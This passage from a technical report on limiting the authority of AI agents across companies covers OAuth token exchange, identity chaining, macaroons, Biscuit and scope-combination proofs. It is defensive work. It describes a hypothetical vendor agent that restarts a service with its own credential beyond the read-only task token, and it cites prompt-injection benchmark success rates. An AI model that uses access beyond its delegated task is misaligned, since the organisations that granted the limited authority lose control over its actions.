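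A more useful limit is a separate set T of actions permitted for this task. The vendor's agent may use V ∩ T, and the contractor's agent may use B ∩ T. With T = {read logs, read tables}, the two agents could discover that the orders table needs an index, but they couldn't add the index or restart anything. The retailer could include restarts in T if it wanted to allow them.

T can contain permissions that the on-call agent lacks, so the on-call agent can't be their source. Someone entitled to request those actions on the retailer's behalf has to define T. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that every agent's authority be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. When an automatic alert starts the work at two in the morning, that would have to be a standing grant someone at the retailer approved earlier.

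### Tallam's conditions for delegation

Tallam calls the general problem "authorization propagation", the task of keeping access rules intact while agents retrieve data, delegate work and combine results across changing boundaries. The formal model's two functions are auth(s, r, t), which returns "allow" or "deny" for a subject s that wants to use resource r at time t, and delegate(s₁, s₂, t), which returns the set of permissions P that s₁ transfers to s₂ at time t.

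When a person h starts work that passes through agents a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the system has to determine the authority of each agent. Tallam calls this part of the problem transitive delegation and sets four conditions for it:

- Each agent's authority has limits, and an auditor can inspect it.
- Authority does not accumulate along the chain.
- The authorization of h is necessary for any later access, but not sufficient.
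- An administrator can revoke the delegation at any point in the chain.

Tallam rejects two simpler rules. The first gives every agent all of h's authority, which breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The second lets each agent use only its own service account, which may leave it unable to finish its task. In the retailer's chain, the second rule instead allows too much, because the vendor's account has far more permissions than the task needs.

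The third condition depends on who counts as h. If h is the on-call agent, the condition forbids the restart, because that agent is not allowed to restart anything. If h is the retailer's head of operations, who can order restarts under the hosting contract, the restart can go ahead if the vendor's policy also allows it. Companies need to decide who h is before they write a policy or issue a token, and they cannot determine this from the A2A message alone.

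Correct permissions at every step don't guarantee an acceptable result. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can read the shared deal documents but not a restricted memo about a possible liability. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but another agent should not present it as complete. Several permitted documents can also together reveal something the reader has no right to know, a problem Tallam calls unsolved in general.

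### Delegated authority and the receiver's own authority

Suppose the retailer sends the vendor's agent a task token that only permits reading logs. The agent uses it to read the logs, concludes that a restart would help, and restarts checkout with the vendor's credential. The server accepts the command because the credential is valid. The agent hasn't exceeded the token's limits, because it didn't use the token for the restart.

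The main weakness of any control that works only on what the sender passes along is that it doesn't affect the receiver's own authority, the permission the receiving agent already had. A token can limit delegated authority, the permission that comes with the task. The receiver must also be restricted to that delegated authority while it works on the task.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) gives this a formal basis. Each step i in a chain of work has a set of privileges Cᵢ, and a valid next step can have only privileges from that set (Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ). A privilege missing from the first set, C₀, therefore can't appear later in a valid chain. If the retailer leaves restarts out of C₀, a restart with the vendor's own credential is not a valid part of the retailer's task.

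An invalid restart can still happen. Gallo states that preventing such effects also requires complete mediation and causal attribution (knowing which request caused each action). The vendor's agent might restart checkout tonight for the retailer and next week for scheduled maintenance, using the same account, server and command. Gallo shows that a policy that doesn't use a request's history must allow both restarts or deny both.

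The cause of an action can also be ambiguous. If the vendor's own monitoring reported the slow server a minute before the retailer's message arrived, the agent could attribute the restart to the report or to the message.

The safest way to stop an agent from using its general permissions is probably to withhold them during the task. The vendor could run the retailer's job in a separate process that holds only the task token. Stevens does something similar with email. The assistant can only propose a message, so it has no mail token to misuse if someone manipulates it. After an employee approves the message, the backend obtains a token from that employee's sign-in and sends it. The vendor could build the same arrangement for restarts, but the retailer could not confirm through A2A that it had done so.

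### OWASP's category for identity and privilege abuse

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes this area in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* as "Identity & Privilege Abuse" (ASI03). According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, describes the risk as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. This can happen through stored credentials, inherited roles or permissions that nobody meant to pass on. In the presentation's example, a weaker agent acquires a stronger agent's token during a handoff and then uses it on behalf of an outsider.

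That description fits cases where one agent passes its authority to another along with the work, and one of the recommended remedies, tokens bound to a workflow, should help with those. But the vendor's agent restarted checkout using permission it already had, not a credential passed to it. The restart could therefore still happen even if the retailer followed that advice carefully.

### How Eon passes on the user's identity

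The data company Eon also discusses identity in its account of its A2A system, published by the Agentic AI Foundation. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customer records, support requests and call transcripts. A main agent chooses a specialist for each question. About twenty specialists run inside the same service as the main agent, which can reach them with an ordinary function call.

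Three kinds of specialist had to run separately:

- The triage agent holds credentials for production systems that Buzz should not have, and Eon releases it together with its backend.
- The "Eon agent" manages the definitions and metrics that give a customer's data its meaning, and Eon updates it whenever the data model changes.
- The third need not belong to Eon at all. A customer's administrator may want to connect an agent that the customer's own team built, whose code Eon will never see.

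Moving the triage agent out keeps its credentials away from Buzz, but doesn't by itself limit what Buzz can ask the triage agent to do with them. The triage agent still has to decide which requests justify using them.

The Eon agent needs the identity of the person asking, because the right answer can depend on it. "Active customer", for example, can mean different things across teams and regions. If a question arrives without the person's identity, the remote agent answers as a service account. Eon's engineers therefore put the identity into `context_id`, an A2A field that groups related messages, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent extracts the user and session from it and reads the data catalog with the user's own token, so the answer respects that person's role.

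The method depends on Eon's control of both the code that fills in the `context_id` field and the code that interprets it, which its own engineers wrote. The field holds only a label, and anyone able to write to it could enter another user's name, so the remote agent has to trust the sender to fill it in honestly. Another company's agent would have no reason to interpret the label this way or to trust it. Under version 1.0 of A2A, clients are also not supposed to supply their own `context_id` unless they understand how the server will process it.

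Eon's engineers would choose A2A again, but they want the protocol to include a proper field for the person making the request. That field would not be enough for the retailer and its vendor, because the vendor would also need a way to verify the name, and its servers would need that person's permissions.

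## Can a token carry the user's identity and limits into another organization?

Eon's engineers wanted A2A to have a field for the person making a request, but another company would also need proof that the name in the field is correct. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, can supply that proof in a signed token. If the retailer and the hosting vendor have agreed to trust each other's signatures, the vendor can learn from a token whom the on-call agent works for and what that person has allowed. The limits are harder to carry across than the name, because they apply only when the vendor's agent uses the token.

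### Access tokens, audience and scope

OAuth lets a program use someone's account without having the password. The person approves access at an authorization server, which gives the program an access token. The program sends the token with each request, and the server that holds the data checks it before responding.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short signed texts made up of named fields called claims. The `iss` claim names the server that issued the token, `sub` names the person, and `exp` gives the time the token expires. The audience, `aud`, names the server the token is meant for, so a log server should reject a token addressed to the deployment system. The scope lists the permitted actions in words the service's owner chooses, such as `logs.read`.

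According to *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a request for several scopes at several servers is a request for every combination of scope and server. A token with the scopes "read" and "write" and the audiences "log server" and "deployment system" therefore permits four combinations. These include writing to the deployment system, even if the agent only needed to write to the log server. Using a separate token for each server would avoid this.

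Ordinary OAuth assumes that a person is nearby to approve requests, but an agent may act hours later and call several services for one task. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth leaves agents two poor choices: replaying the user's own token or using a broad key that rarely changes.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

Token exchange is a better choice. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published this OAuth extension in January 2020 as RFC 8693. An agent sends its authorization server a token that represents the user and asks for a new one, naming the target server and the scope it wants. If the agent also sends a token that proves its own identity, the authorization server can issue a token that names both the user and the agent.

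Jones and colleagues call it delegation when an agent presents its own token along with the user's. Without the agent's token, the result is impersonation, and the target server can't tell the agent from the user. The user's token can also include a `may_act` claim, which names a party that is allowed to act for the user.

In the retailer's case, the user could be the head of operations, who has approved a standing grant for incidents at night. After the on-call agent hands the task to the vendor's operations agent, the vendor's authorization server might issue this token for reading the server logs:

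```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.vendor.example",
  "aud": "https://logs.vendor.example",
  "exp": 1796439600,
  "sub": "head-of-operations@retailer.example",
  "scope": "logs.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://operations-agent.vendor.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://oncall-agent.retailer.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The token lets the operations agent read logs on behalf of the retailer's head of operations until 3 a.m. UTC on December 5, 2026. The outer `act` claim names the agent now acting, and the nested one names the agent that passed on the work. If the operations agent handed the task to a third agent, the outer claim would name that agent and the other two names would move one level inward.

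Under RFC 8693, the log server may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the request. Earlier actors in the nest are "informational only". The log server can therefore refuse the operations agent, but it can't refuse the request because the on-call agent appears further in. The vendor can apply a rule against the on-call agent earlier, when its authorization server first admits that agent, because the on-call agent is then the current actor.

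The nested `act` claims may also be incomplete, because RFC 8693 lets each authorization server decide whether to include them. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a company gateway that gets a full trail from tokens with one more level of `act` for each hop, but in that design a single sign-on system writes every level. Nested claims record the original chain when servers include them, so *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents, overstates the problem when it says that token exchange leaves no such record. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path across successive exchanges.

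A simple configuration mistake can also undermine the exchange. In the gateway just described, the sign-on system has to check that the user's token was meant for the agent's application. The paper reports that the most common error is to check for the gateway's name instead, even though only the new token is meant for the gateway.

### Identity chaining from the retailer to the vendor

The vendor's log server accepts tokens from the vendor's authorization server and has no reason to accept the retailer's. The two companies are separate trust domains, meaning that each has its own administrator and its own source of identities and policy. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, connect such domains by combining token exchange with an older standard for signed grants. For the slow checkout, it would work like this:

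1. The on-call agent finds the vendor's authorization server, either from a file that the vendor publishes or from a fixed setting.
2. It sends its current token to the retailer's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the vendor's server. It can ask for less than its token permits, such as `logs.read` alone.
3. The retailer's server applies its own policy and signs a grant that names the head of operations. The grant in the specification's example expires after 60 seconds.
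4. The agent presents the grant to the vendor's authorization server.
5. The vendor's server verifies the signature with the retailer's public key, checks that the grant is addressed to it, and identifies the person. It must refuse if it can't identify the person, and it may refuse for reasons of its own. Otherwise it issues a local access token.
6. The agent sends its A2A message to the vendor's operations agent with the new token in the web headers.

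The vendor still controls its own servers. If the grant includes restarts but the vendor doesn't let customers order them at night, its server can leave that permission out of the local token.

Each server may also rewrite the claims. The vendor may know the head of operations under a different user name, and the retailer may want to remove details the vendor doesn't need. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the type of account. They don't define a format for the rewritten claims, so the two companies must agree on what each one means. If `logs.read` at the vendor includes database logs with customers' addresses, the retailer could permit more than it intended.

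The vendor's server should not issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. When the access token expires, the on-call agent can present the original grant again if it is still valid and the vendor allows reuse. Otherwise the agent has to request a new grant from the retailer's server, and the retailer can refuse each request.

The retailer's tool gateway could carry out steps 2 to 5 for the agent and request only `logs.read` every time, just as it could write the declaration in AGNTCY's proposal. Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the authorization server obtains the foreign token for its clients.

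### On to the log server and the contractor

The token from step 5 only gets the on-call agent through the operations agent's door. To read the logs, the operations agent exchanges it at the vendor's authorization server for a token addressed to the log server, like the sample above. To involve the database contractor, the operations agent repeats the six steps with the vendor's server as the issuer of the grant and the contractor's server as the recipient. The whole repair needs at least seven credentials:

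| Credential | Issuer | Presented by | Presented to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting token | Retailer | On-call agent | Retailer's authorization server |
| First grant | Retailer | On-call agent | Vendor's authorization server |
| Access token | Vendor | On-call agent | Operations agent |
| Access token | Vendor | Operations agent | Log server |
| Second grant | Vendor | Operations agent | Contractor's authorization server |
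| Access token | Contractor | Operations agent | Database agent |
| Access token | Contractor | Database agent | Orders database |

The retailer issues only the first two. Its authorization server is not involved in the handoff to the contractor and may never receive any record of it.

The contractor never sees anything the retailer signed. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to a single authorization server, so that the vendor's server can't pass the retailer's grant on to another company. This prevents misuse, but it leaves the contractor with only the vendor's word that the work began with the retailer's head of operations. An attacker who took over the vendor's authorization server could name any customer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes a related formal result showing that a single unverifiable agent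 undermines verification for every agent after it in the chain.

### Standards and drafts

Identity chaining is close to becoming a published standard. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, reports that the IETF's steering group approved it over the summer as a Proposed Standard, the same level as RFC 8693. DeCock follows these standards for Duende, which sells identity software. In late October 2026 the identity chaining document was still waiting for an editor and had no RFC number.

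Most of the related work is much less settled. The IETF's OAuth group has agreed to develop its working-group drafts, but they may still change a great deal. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which has no official standing. DeCock cites one count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed for the OAuth group alone. The statuses of the working-group drafts below come from the IETF's mid-June 2026 list, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*.

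| Work | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | A new token for another server, agent or scope | Proposed Standard since 2020 |
| Identity chaining | A grant that another domain's server can accept | Approved as a Proposed Standard, awaiting publication |
| Identity assertion grant | A first hop based on the company's existing sign-in | Working-group draft |
| Transaction tokens | A signed record of a request inside one domain | Working-group draft, in its last call |
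| Client ID metadata document | A web address as the client's identity | Working-group draft |
| Identity continuation assertion | Later hops without another sign-in | Individual draft |
| Transaction tokens for agents | An adaptation of transaction tokens to agents | Individual draft |
| Actor profile | One format for `act` across token types | Individual draft |
| AAuth | A new protocol for agents' identity and access | Individual draft |

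The identity assertion grant is probably the easiest way to make the first hop. Many companies let employees sign in to outside services with a work account, so those services already trust the company's identity provider. If the retailer's engineers sign in to the vendor's control panel this way, the on-call agent can exchange proof of a sign-in for a grant that the vendor accepts. The IETF's summary of the draft describes the shared enterprise identity provider as the coordinator.

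After the first hop, the vendor's agent may have no fresh proof that the user signed in. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token with verifiable evidence of the chain so far. An authorization server can use it to issue the next grant without asking the user to sign in again, which helps if the head of operations is asleep. The token is mainly meant for services that share an identity provider. It would therefore work for the database contractor only if the contractor also accepted sign-ins from the retailer's identity provider, which seems unlikely for a company the retailer has never dealt with.

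Transaction tokens are designed for use inside one company, where a single request may pass through a dozen services. The token records who started the request, its purpose and its parameters. It also contains internal details that outsiders should not see. DeCock describes a newer draft in which the authorization server reads the transaction token, strips those details and issues a grant for the partner company, so the token never leaves the first company. Another version adapts transaction tokens to requests that AI agents handle.

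Several kinds of token can contain an `act` claim, but no specification gives them a common format. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) proposes one, along with a label for the kind of actor and rules for tying actors to cryptographic keys. This could let both the vendor and the contractor read the nested `act` claims in the sample token.

A client ID metadata document describes an agent to servers it has never registered with. The agent uses the document's web address as its identifier, and the server can fetch the document when the agent first calls. This helps the server establish which program is calling, but not whether the head of operations authorized it.

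South and other researchers proposed a fuller extension of OAuth for authenticated delegation. According to the summary in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, the extension adds credentials and descriptive data for agents and translates permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that an auditor can inspect. A company could adopt it while keeping its existing login system.

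### AAuth

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol rather than extending OAuth. Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, argues that an OAuth client has an identity only at servers where somebody has registered it. In AAuth, an agent has an identifier tied to a web domain and a public key that anyone can look up. The agent signs every request with the matching private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

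A "person server" represents the user or organization behind the agent. When the agent needs access to a service, the service signs a description of the access required. The agent sends this description to the person server, which can compare it with an approved description of the task, called a mission, and ask the person if necessary. If the service has its own authorization server, the two servers jointly determine whether to grant access.

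At the second hop, this would require the vendor's agent to go back to the retailer's person server and show the token it received from the on-call agent before it could use the retailer's authority with the contractor. The retailer would learn about the contractor and could refuse. The vendor might object to revealing its subcontractors to its customers and having to wait for a customer's server before it can fix a database.

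AAuth has no claim for the delegation chain, although earlier versions had one. A service can identify its immediate caller from the signature, and Hardt argues that the service has no relationship with the parties further back and can't evaluate them. The person server keeps the chain instead.

AAuth also doesn't require permissions to shrink at each hop. Hardt's example is a flight-booking service that has a payment company charge a card, which neither the traveler nor the traveler's agent could do directly. A strict subset rule would block the booking, and also a restart that only the vendor's agent can perform. AAuth relies on the person server to evaluate each hop, so its protection depends on how well that server, or the person or AI model behind it, interprets the request.

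The design is still changing quickly. Hardt's July 2026 version had four ways for an agent to obtain access, and the September version has five. Companies can experiment with the design, but writing it into a long-term contract would be risky.

### Trust before the first message

Identity chaining works only if the vendor's authorization server has the retailer's public key and accepts the retailer as an issuer of grants. *AIP* criticizes OAuth for requiring domains to make such arrangements in advance. The retailer and its hosting vendor already have a contract, so adding a key and a list of permitted scopes is a modest job.

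The need to arrange trust in advance is a bigger obstacle to the open market of agents that A2A's public cards suggest. If each of 50 companies wanted direct trust with every other, they would need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 relationships. An agent that discovers a useful helper can't wait for both companies' legal departments to approve a new relationship.

AAuth lets a person server vouch for a user at a service it has no prior agreement with. But the service still has to decide whether to trust that server, and a valid signature from an unfamiliar server is a weak reason to let an outsider restart a system. The prior trust that identity chaining needs therefore seems less like a flaw than a requirement for letting outsiders act on important systems.

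### A recorded chain need not shrink

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the permissions along it. The sample token could gain five more levels of `act` and still permit the same actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that under token exchange, a client may even request and receive scopes that an intermediary in the chain never had.

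The identity chaining specification answers part of this question. Authorization servers need to check that the requested scopes are no more powerful than those of the token the client presents. If the on-call agent's token permits only `logs.read`, the retailer's server should refuse to issue a grant for restarts.

That check stops permissions from growing if every server performs it, but it doesn't make them shrink. The contractor can't tell from a grant whether the vendor's server performed it. The check also requires a way to compare scopes. Gallo's rule that each step's privileges must come from the previous step's set can be applied only if both sets use the same vocabulary. The vendor's `logs.read` and the contractor's `tables.read` are different actions on different resources, so neither is a subset of the other.

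The retailer could avoid the problem by including `tables.read` from the start, but only if it knows about the contractor and the names the contractor uses for permissions. Hardt doubts that companies will agree on a shared vocabulary. He says that adoption of User-Managed Access, an earlier standard for sharing resources across domains, stalled because the parties could not agree on what permissions meant.

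Even a correct list of scopes can allow a harmful combination of actions. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email, with nothing to stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. In the retailer's case, the vendor's agent might legitimately need to read logs and message the contractor, but it could then send the contractor logs full of customers' addresses.

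In OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope. Some capability tokens let the holder narrow a permission before passing it on, without going back to the server. Task-bound authorization details can describe an action more exactly than a scope does.

### The vendor's agent can use another credential

Even if every server works correctly, none of the seven credentials limits the receiver's own authority. An operations agent that receives a token permitting only `logs.read` can still use its own account to restart checkout.

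Hardt acknowledges a similar limit in AAuth. A person approves a list of tools in advance, but the list only records the agreement, because no party accountable under the protocol observes what an agent does locally. The access token is the only enforceable control, and it covers only remote services that require it.

The vendor could withhold the agent's general permissions during customers' jobs and configure the restart service to require a token that names a customer. The retailer's limit would then bind the agent, but only because of the vendor's configuration, which the retailer can't inspect through OAuth. A company worried about a restart at the wrong moment should write this arrangement into the contract before relying on scopes.

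### The case for building on OAuth

Supporters of identity chaining can reply that companies need to buy and learn very little to use it. DeCock says that developers can already build it with Duende's existing product, although Duende has not committed to formal support. The gateway in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* also uses token exchange with a company's existing sign-on system. *AIP* proposes a different protocol between companies, but prefers OAuth for people using services within one domain because its software and security properties are well understood. These examples show that the parts work, but they do not yet show that many separate companies have connected them for agents.

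They can also argue that the vendor should be free to decide what to allow. Its servers may run shops for other customers, and letting one retailer's token override the policy that protects them all would be reckless. Under identity chaining, the retailer decides what to request and the vendor decides what to allow, which is how their contract already divides responsibility.

For companies with such a contract, this seems a good reason to start with OAuth. It lets the retailer send a precise limit and an honest vendor apply it. If the vendor's servers record the token's claims, an engineer investigating the incident can also see the retailer's on-call agent and head of operations listed beside each log query, not just the vendor's agent.

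## Can each handoff be made to pass on less authority?

A capability token, which contains its holder's permissions, lets an agent pass on less authority than it received without asking an authorization server. The agent adds another limit to the token and sends it on, and the server that receives the final request enforces every limit. Security engineers call this attenuation. Each handoff can narrow the permission but not widen it. The cryptography is more than ten years old and works well. Deciding what counts as "narrower" is the harder problem when three companies describe their systems differently.

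### Building a macaroon

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose authority any holder can narrow without contacting the server that issued it. A macaroon works like a web cookie with added conditions, called "caveats".

The construction relies on a keyed hash (HMAC), a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short value that looks random. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but nobody without the key can produce the value for a new text or work back from a value to the key.

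Suppose the hosting vendor's management server handles log queries and restarts. It keeps a secret root key K and issues a macaroon to the retailer's gateway, which narrows it for the vendor's operations agent. The operations agent narrows it again for the contractor's database agent.

| Who sends it to whom | Text added | Signature | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's server to retailer's gateway | A random identifier, `id` | s₀ = HMAC(K, `id`) | Read any of the retailer's server logs and restart any of its services |
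| Gateway to operations agent | `operation = read` | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, `operation = read`) | Read any of those logs |
| Operations agent to database agent | `log = slow-queries` | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, `log = slow-queries`) | Read the slow-query log |

Each signature serves as the key for the next one. A recipient gets all the texts but only the latest signature. When the database agent presents its macaroon, the vendor's server starts from K, recomputes the three signatures in order, and compares the last one with the signature it received. It then checks the request against each caveat and rejects a restart because the operation isn't "read".

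If the database agent deletes `operation = read`, the server will compute HMAC(s₀, `log = slow-queries`) instead. The agent can't supply that value because it never received s₀. It could add `operation = restart`, but a request would then have to be both a read and a restart. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) proved three versions of the scheme secure.

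The narrowing affects only the recipient. The operations agent still has s₁, so it can keep reading the other logs. A macaroon also works for anyone who steals it, which is a good reason to add an expiry time or tie it to one network address.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the retailer's gateway could require confirmation from the retailer's own approval service. The gateway would generate a new key and put two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the approval service and one for the vendor's server. If the approval service approves, it uses the key to build a second macaroon, and the agent presents both macaroons. The vendor's server can check the second one even if it has no relationship with the approval service.

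Macaroons take little computing time because they use keyed hashes. A keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds on the team's test server, compared with 458 for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method. But only the server that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key. Anyone with that key can rewrite the caveats, so the vendor can't safely share it with the contractor.

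### Biscuit and public-key chains

Biscuit, a token format whose specification the Eclipse Foundation hosts, keeps the idea of adding limits but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The same two handoffs would go like this:

1. The vendor's server writes a first block that permits reading logs and restarting services. It creates a new pair of keys, then signs the block and the new public key with its root private key. The retailer's gateway receives the signed block and the new private key.
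2. The gateway writes a second block that permits only reading. It creates another pair of keys and signs the block and the newest public key with the private key it received. It sends the operations agent both blocks and the newest private key.
3. The operations agent adds a third block for the slow-query log in the same way and sends the result to the database agent.

A server that holds the vendor's root public key can verify the signatures block by block. The database agent can't drop the second block, because it would need the private key that the gateway kept. Nobody can forge a token with the root public key, so the vendor can give it to anybody.

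The blocks contain facts and checks in a version of Datalog, a small logic language. According to Biscuit's Haskell documentation, a verifier supplies the public key and its own rules, and must enforce all the checks in the token.

The contractor's database server could therefore use public keys to verify a token first issued by the vendor, without the companies sharing a secret. The companies would still have to agree on what each signature can authorize, including whether the vendor's signature can grant authority over the orders table.

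### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* adds rules for how to identify an agent and where to put a token in an A2A message, neither of which Biscuit specifies. An agent publishes its identity in an Agent Card field named `aip_identity`, and a sender puts the token in the task's metadata as `aip_token`. The receiving agent verifies the whole chain before it accepts the task.

The token's first block names the person or system that started the work and sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of handoffs. At each handoff, the sender adds and signs a block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason. If the retailer allowed one handoff, the vendor's operations agent could accept the task but could not extend the token to the contractor's agent. A2A has no such handoff limit, and this one works only if the contractor's agent checks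 it.

The spending ceiling applies to each token separately, so it doesn't limit total spending. With a ceiling of $5, the operations agent could give two contractors $5 each. *AIP* leaves it to the surrounding software to track the total.

The protocol rejected all 600 attempts in a test of six kinds of attack, including an expired token, a forged token, and a call to an email tool when the token permitted only searching. An ordinary signed token stopped four kinds but missed an extra handoff and a handoff with no stated reason. It could hardly have caught those two, because they break rules that *AIP* itself introduces. The test amounts to six successful checks, each repeated 100 times. An agent can also satisfy the rule about reasons with a meaningless word.

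The protocol adds little overhead. Each block adds about 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five handoffs took less than a millisecond. In a small trial with two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. All of this ran on one machine, and testing the A2A part between organizations is a planned next step.

### Combining scopes in *Bounded Agents*

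The caveats in the retailer's macaroon apply to one request at a time, so they can't prevent a harmful combination of permitted requests. *Bounded Agents* adds a session history and rules about which actions must not occur together.

A scope in this model has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, and D the permitted classes of data. X contains pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the infrastructure combines the sender's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

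S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and it inherits every prohibition that appears in either. For the slow checkout, the calculation might look like this:

| Part | Retailer's scope for the task | Vendor's scope for the operations agent | Combined scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Server logs, checkout service, orders table | Server logs, checkout service, deployment system | Server logs, checkout service |
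| Actions | Read, restart, send outside | Read, restart, deploy, send outside | Read, restart, send outside |
| Data | Operational | Operational, customer | Operational |
| Prohibited pairs | Read + send outside | Restart + deploy | Both pairs |

The operations agent may read the logs and restart checkout, but it can't access the orders table or customers' data. The ban on combining restarts with deployments has no further effect, because the agent has already lost permission to deploy.

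The other prohibited pair stops the agent from reading logs and then emailing them to a stranger, but it also stops the agent from telling the contractor about the slow query it found in those logs. The administrators could fix this by defining "message the contractor" as a separate type of action. The protection depends on how finely the types of action are defined.

Rules that prohibit pairs of actions can miss an attack with more steps, such as copying a file to a shared folder and then sending it from there as an internal message. The software accompanying *Bounded Agents* therefore also accepts prohibited sequences of three or more actions.

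### Why reachable damage cannot grow

*Bounded Agents* also gives each resource r a damage score between 0 and 1, written blast(r). The agent at position i in the chain has a damage ceiling βmax(i), and βused(i) is the amount that the chain has used so far. The agent can reach this set of resources:

BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(i) − βused(i)}

Suppose the server logs score 0.1 and the checkout service scores 0.5. If an agent has a ceiling of 0.8 and the chain has used 0.2, the agent has 0.6 left and can reach both. If the next agent has a ceiling of 0.6 and the chain has by then used 0.3, that agent has 0.3 left and can reach the logs but not the checkout service.

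The proof that BR(i) never grows takes three steps:

1. Combining scopes only removes resources, so R(i) is a subset of R(i − 1).
2. The ceiling can't rise at a handoff, and the recipient inherits everything the chain has already used. The remaining amount therefore can't rise either.
3. A smaller remaining amount admits the same resources or fewer. Both sets in the formula have shrunk or stayed the same, and so has their intersection. The argument repeats at every handoff.

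An attacker who takes over the third agent in a chain can therefore reach no more than the second agent could. But the guarantee allows the set to stay the same size, so an administrator who never narrows it gets no extra protection. The scores are also human estimates. If somebody scores the orders table too low, the proof still holds, but the damage can be much worse than estimated.

A second theorem is that if X includes at least one necessary pair of actions for every outcome the administrators want to prevent, no series of permitted actions can produce such an outcome. The gateway has to check actions one at a time, because otherwise two agents acting at the same moment could each perform half of a prohibited pair.

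### Results and lost utility

*Bounded Agents* reports 3,154 test cases. Most come from InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo, three public benchmarks that test agents against planted instructions or malicious tools.

| Test | Cases | Result with the system on |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of 2 to 8 hops | 99 | All behaved as intended |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 544 | No attack succeeded |
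| InjecAgent, direct harm | 510 | 60.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | 15% succeeded |
| AgentDojo, with the attacker's call inserted | 609 | 3% succeeded |
| AgentDojo, completing the user's task | 949 | Completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
| Attacks and controls designed for this system | 43 | One of 24 attack variants succeeded |

The test with inserted calls is especially useful because it doesn't depend on whether the model falls for a trick. The software inserts the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. No attempt to steal data succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding a false calendar event.

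The main gap, shown by the direct-harm result, is that a single permitted action can have harmful details, such as the wrong recipient for a payment, without breaking any rule about scope or combinations. The list of prohibited pairs also has to be complete. Leaving out one pair in the test raised the success rate for stealing data on InjecAgent from zero to 39.9%.

The system substantially reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. Compared with running without it, completion fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions outright. The largest drop was in banking, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setting. A retailer might accept that loss for an agent that can restart its shop, but probably not for one that only writes reports.

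Only the 99 delegation chains in the evaluation are mainly about handoffs, and they were written for this system. The large benchmarks mostly support the rules about combinations and declared tasks.

Above all, *Bounded Agents* assumes one trusted infrastructure for the whole chain. The same system has to identify every agent, combine the scopes, keep the history and approve each tool call. But the retailer, the vendor and the contractor each run their own system. If the vendor's gateway records that its agent read a file and the contractor's gateway records that its agent sent a message outside, neither gateway has a record of both actions. The companies could share one gateway, but the contractor would then have to route its database work through a system that someone else controls.

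### AgentCap's check of the whole chain

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use a simpler rule for delegation. Each token permits one action a on one resource r, for a limited number of calls b, until a time e, with d further handoffs allowed. A token derived from it must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

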